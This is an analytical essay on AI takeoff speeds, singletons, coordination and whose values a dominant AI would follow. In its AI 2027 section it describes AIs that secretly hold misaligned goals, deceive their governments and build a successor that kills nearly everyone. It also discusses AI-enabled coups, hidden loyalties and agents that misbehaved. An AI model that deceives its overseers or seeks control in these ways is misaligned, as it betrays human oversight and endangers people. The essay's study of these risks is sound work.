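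Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Hanson treated one comparison, the farming and industrial revolutions, as the only relevant one. Hanson denied this, saying that he gave priority to ideas economists had already tested on real growth over untested new ones. This is sensible as a starting point, but three past jumps cannot rule out a fourth of a different kind. Yudkowsky had even less evidence, since his main precedents were the beginning of natural selection and the arrival of humans.

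Hanson's future might not be good for human communities. Fast machine minds would hold key positions of authority, and he expected slow committees and regulators to lose their influence. If machines could do every job, wages might fall too low for most people to live on, though people who owned land or shares could still live comfortably. So even if Hanson was right that no single project would take over, a town council could have very little to decide.

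### Whether AI systems can share what they learn

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed on the technical question of whether one AI can acquire something useful from another without redoing the work of learning it.

In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Shared AI Wins*, Yudkowsky says that it would be very difficult for AIs with different designs to trade knowledge. If two such AIs each see an apple for the first time, each will form its own concept of it in what is effectively a private language. It would usually be easier for the second AI to learn about apples from scratch than to translate the first one's concept. If knowledge is this hard to trade, an AI that gets ahead can keep its gains to itself.

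Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible styles and then settle on a few standards. Groups that share a standard can build on one another's improvements, and they usually beat a loner who starts from nothing. He therefore expected AI projects that shared their work to beat those that didn't.

Hanson was closer to the truth about sharing. Most leading developers now use variants of the same design, the transformer. Their models can exchange information in ordinary language, and one company can train its model on the answers of another company's model, a technique called distillation. But Yudkowsky was right that knowledge inside one model does not transfer easily. For example, nobody can copy the concept of an apple from Claude into a rival model.

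Yudkowsky was also closer to the truth about where an AI's knowledge would come from. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the hope that a clever mathematical design could reach human-level intelligence from raw data alone. He had more sympathy with Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than two decades entering common-sense facts, largely by hand. Language models have since learned far more than Cyc ever contained, mostly from raw text. Nobody has emulated a human brain. But Yudkowsky did not foresee the success of language models either, and he later acknowledged that deep learning had improved faster and earlier than his position in the debate had suggested.

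*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tries to score the two men's forecasts. To avoid cherry-picking, it uses a single document, the collected debate, whose contents run from 2008 to 2013. This is a fair way to compare what each expected of AI research, but it cannot settle the main disagreement, because no AI system has yet taken over the work of improving itself.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

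Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to make the dispute more precise. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligent a system becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He proposed that each side draw a curve of these returns and say which explanations of them it thought history had already ruled out. The evidence he discussed included the progress of chess programs.

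Yudkowsky and Hanson had already debated the evolution of the human brain in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that evolution had not run into steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, because human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and have much the same structure, yet people can do things that no chimpanzee can. Hanson answered that a factor of four was nowhere near enough to show this. Another explanation for the human advantage is that language lets people learn from strangers and the dead, so much of what makes a human more capable than a chimpanzee comes from other humans.

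More recent models of a "software intelligence explosion", including Forethought's, describe these returns with a single number, usually written r. It is how many times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so software twice as good does research twice as fast. Suppose also that the first doubling takes a year.

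- If r is 2, the next doubling takes about eight and a half months and the one after that six. Progress keeps accelerating.
- If r is 1, every doubling takes a year.
- If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that four.

So progress accelerates only while r is above 1. r may fall below that, because researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first. The calculation also assumes that research needs only better software. If progress depends on large experiments, a fixed stock of chips will limit it even when r is high.

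A high r would mean that AI research accelerates once AI systems do it, whether one company owns those systems or a hundred do, so it would not show that Yudkowsky was right about a single project.

### Smooth but fast

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, took up the argument in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) and proposed a test that anyone could check afterwards. A takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a "slow" takeoff would be extraordinary, because doubling output in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the current rate.

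Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it. Companies will profit from that weaker system and invest in the next. By the time the excellent one arrives, the world will already have changed a great deal, and many well-funded competitors will have done most of the easy work. A small project would then have little chance of suddenly overtaking them. On this view, a slower takeoff brings large changes sooner, because useful AI arrives before the most powerful AI.

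Yudkowsky responded to the essay in September 2021, in a written conversation with Christiano that they published as a transcript. He still expected a much sharper break. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

World output may also be a poor warning signal. Hospitals, builders and governments adopt new tools slowly, so AI could become extremely good at research before it had much effect on the economy. The takeoff could then fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even though AI had improved smoothly.

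Smooth progress can also be too fast for politics. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year, which would make the whole transition shorter than many parliamentary terms.

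Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned the idea of an AI that improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. AI research consists of many tasks, such as collecting data, designing a system, training it and testing the result. Developers can automate each task with a separate service that has a limited job and budget. Together the services help develop better services faster, including better research services. This is recursive improvement, but no service has to rewrite itself or have any goal beyond finishing its task. When someone needs a new ability, the research services build another service that provides it.

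If Drexler is right, people could have superhuman help with nearly everything without building a superintelligent agent. His critics reply that customers will want agents, because telling one assistant to run a project is easier than coordinating fifty tools. Companies have since sold AI agents, which supports the critics, although many of these agents call on more specialised programs. Drexler's model also does not specify who owns the services. One company could own the best ones and refuse to sell them, which would give it much the same advantage as Yudkowsky's single project.

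### What a three-month lead is worth

A small lead can become a large one if the leader's AI speeds up its research. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and the leader builds an AI that makes its research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. OpenAI took about that long to get from GPT-4, in March 2023, to GPT-5, in August 2025.

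Small changes to the assumptions have a large effect on this result.

| Assumption | Leader's progress before the follower reaches the same point, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Research becomes ten times faster | 30 |
| As above, and the speed doubles again with every 30 months of progress | 51 |
| Leaked methods let the follower arrive after one month | 10 |
| Research becomes only twice as fast | 6 |
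| The follower is three months' work behind, but already works at five times the old pace | 6 |
| Half the research consists of experiments that the AI cannot speed up | 5.5 |

The experiments matter because they soon take up most of the time. If a project used to take ten months, with five spent on experiments, doing the rest ten times faster shortens it only to five and a half months. More chips would help, so a company with more computing power might pull ahead of one with better ideas.

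The follower that already works at five times the old pace fits Christiano's scenario. Its AI is slightly worse than the leader's but still very useful, so it can do three months' work in about 18 days. Yudkowsky's scenario requires AI to become useful for research quite suddenly, so that followers get little help from their own AI until they cross the same threshold.

Theft changes the result most of all. If spies copy the leader's latest model, the lead in software disappears at once, however large it was. The leader may still have more chips and a staff that understands the model better. Both the leader and the thieves can keep improving the model.

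If both companies end up working ten times faster than before, the leader stays three months ahead by the calendar, which equals 30 months of progress at the old pace. Its lead in progress keeps growing only if research keeps accelerating. Whether 30 months of progress amounts to a decisive strategic advantage depends on what AI can do by then. A company that had GPT-5 while everyone else had GPT-4 could have made a great deal of money, but not conquered the world. The same lead might be far more dangerous if the leader's system could defeat other countries' defences and its rivals' systems could not.

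### The race in 2026

The strongest models come from companies that employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars on chips. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete closely and regularly overtake one another, and no small project has taken over the world. Several developers also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make them work, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. This looks more like Hanson's economy than Yudkowsky's project. But only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, so the leading group is much smaller than a whole economy.

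The evidence about self-improvement is harder to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures from its R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude does. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Its earlier claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code is also self-reported.

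Recursive self-improvement has already begun, if the term is defined broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for everything from research done almost entirely by people to research done mostly by AI. No company has shown that its AI meets Anthropic's narrower definition, which rules out human help.

The share of the work that Claude leads doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, and a three-month lead would be worth about four months. This estimate is rough because the work Claude leads does take some time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead.

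The same calculation shows why a modest gain today is weak evidence about the future. If AI did half the work in no time, research would be twice as fast. At 90% it would be ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. If Yudkowsky is right, progress might therefore look fairly ordinary until shortly before one company got far ahead of the others. If Hanson is right, the last few tasks will be slow to automate, or several companies will automate them at about the same time.

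The current race is also close partly because companies sell their best models, which lets competitors study them and train on their answers. A company whose AI could do most of its research might earn more by keeping that AI to itself. Its competitors would then have much less to copy, and comparisons of the models on sale would make the race look closer than it was.

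## A single authority as an answer to arms races and competition

A close race may keep any one company or country from taking control, but it also gives each a reason to hurry. Bostrom favoured a good singleton partly because it could solve such problems. He listed four that could matter especially for humanity's future: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolution towards ways of life nobody would choose.

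### Arms races

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each build a dangerous weapon or hold back. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A does better by building (4 instead of 3). If B builds, A still does better by building (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both build and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen without anyone being stupid or malicious. Bostrom points out that an arms race is costly even if it never leads to war.

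An authority above both countries could change the result by punishing whoever builds. The penalty must be greater than 1 if the authority always catches the builder, and greater than 2 if it catches the builder only half the time. The authority therefore needs good inspectors as well as power.

Countries can sometimes escape the dilemma without an authority. If they face the same choice every year, each can promise to hold back until the other builds, and to build every year after that. With these payoffs, the promise works if the chance of another round is at least one in three. It fails if the first country to build a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, because the loser then has no later round in which to retaliate.

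The table also assumes that building alone is the best result. If the weapon is an AI that its builder might lose control of, building alone may be worth only 2. Each country would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and they would most need reliable information about each other. So the need for a ruler depends partly on whether leaders expect a superintelligence to obey them.

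### The race to settle space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a race in which nobody can enforce any rules. He wanted to know what a wave of alien colonists would look like to astronomers, and was not arguing for a world government. The model works as follows:

1. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, and their colony grows.
2. The colony launches "seeds" towards other oases. Dust and cosmic rays destroy many of them on the way.
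3. Whoever lands first at an empty oasis keeps it.
4. Colonists differ in what they value, and each colony is free to act on its own values.
5. This goes on for so many generations that selection determines who is at the frontier.

The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found, if the oases ahead are empty, is:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has available for seeds, C is the amount of resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive.

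Hanson's first result is that G, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, must fall to 1 at the frontier. If each frontier colony founded two more, some colonists could launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and still found slightly more than one. They would reach the next oases first, and their descendants would become the new frontier. Others could overtake them in the same way, until nobody could launch any earlier without their lineage dying out.

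For example, suppose a colony starts with one unit of resources and doubles them every ten years. Each seed takes one unit to build, and one seed in a thousand survives. After 100 years, the colony can launch about 1,000 seeds, of which one survives. Colonists who wait for 110 years can launch about 2,000 and found two colonies, but they lose ten years at every stop. Colonists who use some of their resources for music or science fall behind too. The people at the frontier are therefore those who turn everything they can into seeds, nearly all of which are lost.

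Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Behind the frontier, each generation stays longer at its oasis before launching. But as long as colonists keep their ancestors' preferences, they try to reach the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations.

Bostrom cites the model as a prediction of what will happen without a singleton, which is a stronger claim than Hanson established. Hanson said that he had not modelled property rights or other coordination among colonies, and had barely considered slower waves of colonists with different values. If colonists could enforce claims to empty oases, they would have much less reason to hurry, and they might be able to enforce those claims without a single ruler. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour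 "during a crucial era".

*Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, adds that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. If ships could cross very long distances in one flight, settlement would take few generations and competition might have different effects. A patient civilisation could also expand as fast as possible first and build the things it values, such as concert halls, afterwards. The race would use up some of its resources, but it could still spend the rest on what it wanted them for.

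### Inequality and evolution

Bostrom's third worry is that one state, elite group or person will gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. A singleton is the proposed solution, but the winner might also become one. If people create a singleton before anyone has won, they may be able to share the benefits more fairly. A country with an even chance of losing has good reason to agree to this, but it has less reason as it pulls ahead.

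The worry about evolution is that rivals may compete too fiercely to put a way of life before output. Suppose two communities start with equal wealth. One grows at 5% a year, and the other spends more time on festivals and friendship and grows at 4%. After a century, the slower community has 28% of their combined wealth. After five centuries, it has less than 1%. Its members may still live well, but they depend on the goodwill of a much stronger neighbour.

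In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that a singleton could prevent this by changing which ways of life have an advantage. It could, for instance, tax the faster community or protect the slower one's land. Ordinary governments already do something similar with public holidays and limits on working hours, but they cannot impose such rules on rival powers. A singleton could impose them on everyone.

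### Inventions that nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom added a more urgent argument, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

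- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

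Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost everyone refused to use one, a few hundred people could still destroy hundreds of cities. A world government could do little to prevent this unless it could watch people closely enough to stop them. He concludes that general protection against such inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

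In another of his examples, only large states have nuclear weapons, but submarines are easy to track, so a country can destroy its enemy's weapons by striking first. Each side might then attack out of fear that the other was about to. Watching ordinary citizens would not prevent such a war. In the actual Cold War, submarines were very hard to find, so each side could expect the other to strike back. This made a first strike much less attractive, even though no authority stood above the two superpowers.

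Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Someone who accepts it can still prefer narrower measures to a world government, though these protect only against dangers that people have foreseen. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine.

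### One ruler and no way back

Bostrom also gave the main argument against a singleton, which is that it leaves everyone exposed to a single failure. Suppose every state has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a tyranny. Of ten independent states, one will do so on average, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. With a single world state, the chance that no free country remains is one in ten. The average share of people living under tyranny is the same in both cases, at least at first, but a tyranny that is one of ten states has neighbours who can help to correct it. Real states influence one another, so having ten of them gives less protection than this calculation suggests, but it still gives some.

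Tyrannies have often ended because the ruler died, the successors changed course, or soldiers stopped obeying. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI as capable as people could prevent all three. A ruler could store a detailed record of the regime's goals, with many copies to guard against errors. AI officials and soldiers could consult the record whenever they were unsure, and would neither age nor rebel. If no outside power were stronger, such a regime might pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

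This argument is about what would be possible, and it assumes that developers learn to make AI follow goals reliably. Lock-in could also protect something good, such as a constitution that lets people change every other law. But the surveillance that would catch someone assembling a bomb from glass and a battery would also catch someone organising an opposition party, so a singleton would be harder to remove the better it protected against black balls.

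A small group could also seize a singleton that others had set up with good intentions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In Moscow in 1991, for example, troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would make refusals matter less.

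Davidson and his colleagues identified three main dangers. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI that is loyal to that person alone. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into AI that a government later adopts. A few people could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion or hacking to themselves. The suggested safeguards include training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems.

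The last safeguard conflicts with merging all the competitors into a single project, which is a popular way to end a race. The merger would remove the pressure to hurry, but it would also give one project's leaders control of the best AI. Bostrom thought war was a risky way to reach a singleton, but he adds that trying to prevent a singleton could be risky too.

### Rivals that merge

Separate powers can merge into one without conquest. In 1707, Scotland's parliament voted to abolish itself and unite with England, although many Scots opposed the union.

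*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, imagines something similar with AI. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligent AI that secretly does not share its country's aims. The two countries are close to war when their AIs negotiate a peace. Both sides agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to respect the values of both countries. It runs on new chips that are built to reveal tampering and gradually replace the old ones. But the two AIs have designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals, and it later kills nearly everyone.

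The story depends on both AIs having the wrong goals and both governments trusting them anyway, so it is far from inevitable. But it shows a weakness in relying on a balance of power. Two rival AIs restrain each other only while they have more to gain from competing than from making a deal, and the people they represent may be unable to tell when this changes.

### Coordination without a single ruler

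Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals that no individual owns. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin these resources unless a government took control or divided them into private property. Ostrom found many groups that had managed them successfully without either, some for centuries.

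In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids people to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Neighbours can count one another's cows, and those who break the rule pay a fine. Ostrom found similar features in successful groups elsewhere, which usually made their own rules, watched one another, started with small penalties and had easy ways to settle disputes.

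Elinor Ostrom called an arrangement "polycentric" when many decision-making bodies, at different levels, govern themselves but take account of one another. Farmers who share a river might have a committee for each canal, a federation for the whole river, and a national court above them. She later argued that cities, companies and regions should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty.

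This is an alternative to a singleton, and it resembles Tang's network of communities. But it works best when damage is slow and visible. One extra cow does little harm, so the village has time to notice and impose a fine. A dangerous AI might do irreparable harm the first time. But training the strongest models takes huge data centres and chips from very few manufacturers, so the builders may be fairly easy to watch. Inspectors would find it much harder to monitor what someone does with a finished model.

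### The agreements of 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Neither company committed to any particular speed. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month after its own agents had misbehaved, not because of an agreement with its competitors.

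On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the following week Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A bad audit might embarrass a company or worry its investors, but that penalty is probably small compared with the rewards of leading the race.

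The United States and China agreed in the same month to hold talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks were due to begin by November. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, so the term does not mean that either government has a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

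According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) noted.

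Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, as a call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The agreement's scope also depends on which actions count as "major". On the day of the meeting, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

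The incident channel would commit each government to tell the other about serious accidents, but the reported terms include no inspections or penalties. The channel could help a good deal if both governments mainly fear losing control of AI, because each would then want to hold back once it trusted the other to do the same. But sharing information would not get them out of the prisoner's dilemma if each mainly wants to win. The new chip restrictions suggest that the United States is still trying hard to stay ahead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce expires a few weeks later, on 10 January 2027.

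## Extrapolated and blended volition: whose values a dominant AI would follow

Treaties, audits and incident channels affect who builds a powerful AI and how quickly. If one AI came to dominate the world anyway, much would depend on its goals, which someone would have to choose. Two proposals are meant to keep that choice from falling to whoever writes the code. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI works out what people would want if they were wiser, and acts on the wishes they would share. Under coherent blended volition (CBV), people work out a shared view themselves, and the AI follows it.

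### What CEV extrapolates

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B, so doing what he asks would not help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

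CEV applies the same correction to everyone, and to much harder questions. The AI would estimate what people would want if four things were different:

- They know more. Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They think faster or better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks gets another week to find a simpler way.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which Fred himself believes never justifies killing. CEV would leave the murder out.
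- They have grown up further together. The AI models people influencing one another, instead of each person reflecting alone in a padded cell.

The further the AI extrapolates, the harder the result is to explain to the people whose volition it is extrapolating. Yudkowsky called this "distance". At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first. At a long distance, he would find his extrapolated volition incomprehensible.

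### What happens where people disagree

Yudkowsky calls a wish coherent when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree on it, the AI can predict them fairly well, and few people strongly object. Under this standard, a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but it should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If it finds no coherent wish, it should shut down safely.

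Yudkowsky hoped for a fair amount of agreement because hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Each side in a feud wants the other to lose, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. This doesn't show that people would agree, because hatred also adds up when most people hate the same small minority.

The protection for minorities is also weaker than it looks. Before releasing the text, Yudkowsky revised it to say that the AI might not start with the rules about blocking and acting, since they could make a poor first design too hard to replace. He accepted as "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to include a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong and thought that imposing them would amount to taking over the world.

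### Keeping the programmers from ruling

Yudkowsky thought that the programmers of a superintelligence deserved no larger vote than anyone else. Giving the AI a short list of good principles, the obvious alternative to CEV, could leave out much of what people value. If human values have 245 parts and the list covers ten, the AI will disregard the other 235, much as the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sacrifices every attribute missing from its objective. A list would also lock in the moral opinions of one group at one time. People once regarded slavery as normal, and later generations may find some present practices just as bad.

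Yudkowsky tested the proposal by imagining that unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers were building the AI. Afraid of making a mistake, they ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew doing the same job. Telling that programmer to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. They need advice that he would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky thought this would lead both sides to the same rule of extrapolating everyone's wishes, not only those of their own group.

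Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers would still have some power, because they would have to define "knew more" and "thought faster", and different definitions might lead to different futures. He would let them switch the AI off before it took irrevocable action, but not adjust its conclusions. They could try about three versions, since trying many more would amount to picking the result they liked. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

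CEV was meant to be a starting point. Its main task would be to find out what people wanted to replace it with, which might be another AI, a constitution or a legislature. This is why Yudkowsky preferred a collective system to giving each person their own wish. A collective system could later hand power to individuals, but he thought separate individuals could not redesign the rules between them if the programmers had made a mistake.

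### Blending by people instead of by a program

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and his colleague Joel Pitt doubted that people's extrapolated wishes would converge and that anyone could write a program to find out. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they proposed that people work this out themselves, with help from the internet and perhaps from AI.

Goertzel and Pitt give the example of Bob Jones, who often wants to kill all Martians but aspires to be non-violent. CEV would ignore his wish to kill because of that aspiration. In an earlier proposal, coherent aggregated volition, Goertzel had looked for a simple, consistent set of values close to those people already hold. This set would exclude killing Martians because few people want to do it, regardless of what Bob aspires to. But readers took "aggregated" to mean "averaged", so he and Pitt changed the word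 to "blended".

A blend combines the most important parts of several views into something new. If half a town wants a loud bar on the square and half wants silence, the average is a fairly loud bar, which satisfies neither group. A blend might be a café upstairs and a soundproofed cellar for the band.

Goertzel and Pitt suggested roughly this procedure:

1. People with opposed views explore possible futures together in detail. Their model was a method that the facilitator Adam Kahane had used in South Africa as apartheid was ending.
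2. Moderators keep the discussion civil and identify where people's values really differ. An AI might do this for very large groups.
3. The participants combine parts of their views into a new proposal.
4. Each party judges whether the proposal keeps enough of what matters most to it.
5. Developers use the result to shape the AI's goals.

A profile of each person's beliefs might represent that person on routine matters, and the person could still step in on anything contentious. This is less different from CEV than it first appears, since both use a model to represent people.

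The judgement in step 4 protects minorities better than anything in CEV, but it also lets one party hold out for more. Moderators have power too, especially an AI that summarises what millions of people have said. Success in a meeting of a few dozen South Africans is weak evidence that the method would work for eight billion people.

### Three villages and one field

Merging values can fail even when everyone is reasonable. Suppose three villages share a field and must choose whether to keep it as pasture (A), plant a forest (B) or build a solar farm (C).

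| Village | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | B | C |
| East | B | C | A |
| West | C | A | B |

North and West prefer A to B, North and East prefer B to C, and East and West prefer C to A. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each village's own ranking is consistent.

The order of voting then decides the result, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner. If the villages vote on A against B and then put the winner against C, they get the solar farm. If they start with B against C, they keep the pasture, and if they start with A against C, they get the forest.

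The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. With three or more options, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences and ranking each pair of options based only on how people rank that pair, without letting one person's preferences always decide the result.

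This does not prove that CEV is impossible. CEV can use the strength of people's wishes, which rankings leave out. Suppose the villages score the options from 0 to 10:

| Village | A (pasture) | B (forest) | C (solar farm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| East | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| West | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 12 |

The forest wins, assuming that ten points mean the same in every village. If people in West feel everything twice as strongly, and the AI counts their scores double, the totals become 20, 19 and 22, and the solar farm wins. An AI that could read minds would be hard to fool by exaggeration, but its designers would still have to decide how to compare one person's feelings with another's.

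CEV also changes the preferences before combining them. Perhaps West wants the solar farm only because it overestimates the savings on its electricity bills. If it learned the truth, it might rank the pasture first, the solar farm second and the forest last. The pasture would then beat both alternatives, ending the cycle. But better information could also create a cycle. If West had started with the pasture-first ranking and then learned that the savings were larger than it thought, the three villages would have gone from having a clear winner to having none.

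So making each person wiser and more consistent does not guarantee a consistent group. If a cycle remained, Yudkowsky would say that the villages have no coherent wish and that the AI should leave their options open. This is sensible but not neutral, because the field stays a pasture while everyone waits. North wanted a pasture, but the other two villages would both prefer a solar farm.

CBV instead involves looking for an option that is not on the list, such as a thin woodland where sheep can graze, with solar panels on the barns. If there is no such option, CBV cannot solve the problem either.

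### Tang and Shapira on volition

Tang prefers blending, and regards Taiwan's consultation on Uber as a first application of CBV. In the July 2026 interview on SayIt, Tang compared CEV to sending a digital double to the gym with your membership card. The double gets very strong, while you lose your muscles and your friends. Tang compared blending to training in an exoskeleton, which helps you while you still do the exercise yourself.

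This is a good objection for decisions that people value making together, such as planning a town festival. It matters less when people mainly want the right result. Few patients, for example, would want to blend their views with the surgeon's during a heart operation.

Tang had raised another objection in January 2026 on Doom Debates, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, who considers human extinction from AI an imminent danger. Shapira argued that if an AI did harm by following a simple instruction, the problem was that the instruction was too crude, not that it came from above. Once someone understood humanity's true utility function (a measure of how good every outcome is for people) well enough, he saw nothing fundamentally wrong with installing it from the top down.

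Tang answered with the "discontinuity challenge". If digital copies of everyone deliberated for billions of subjective years in five minutes of clock time, their moral conclusions would probably seem "very alien" to the people they were copied from, who would have taken no part in the deliberation. Tang still called this kind of extrapolation an interesting ideal, and a better one to aim for than many others.

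A strange conclusion may be right. As Yudkowsky pointed out, most abolitionists in America in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. But if nobody can follow the AI's reasoning to a strange conclusion, nobody can tell whether it is a moral discovery or a software error. Yudkowsky's preference for medium distances, and for using distant volitions mainly as warnings, reduces this danger. Shapira's argument doesn't address it, because it assumes that someone already has the correct specification and knows it is correct.

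Shapira also replied that either approach could work if people had plenty of time and could undo their mistakes. But he expected them to lose control of AI long before they had enough rounds of trial and error.

Goertzel and Pitt partly foresaw this serious problem for blending. They wrote that a community of AI systems could correct a member that misbehaved, but not one that suddenly became far more powerful than the rest. They also wanted the tools for blending to be ready before the first very powerful systems. One way to gain time would be an "AGI Nanny", an AI that policed the world and blocked more advanced AI until people were ready, then gave up control. The Nanny would itself be a temporary singleton, and Goertzel and Pitt did not know how it could come to power ethically.

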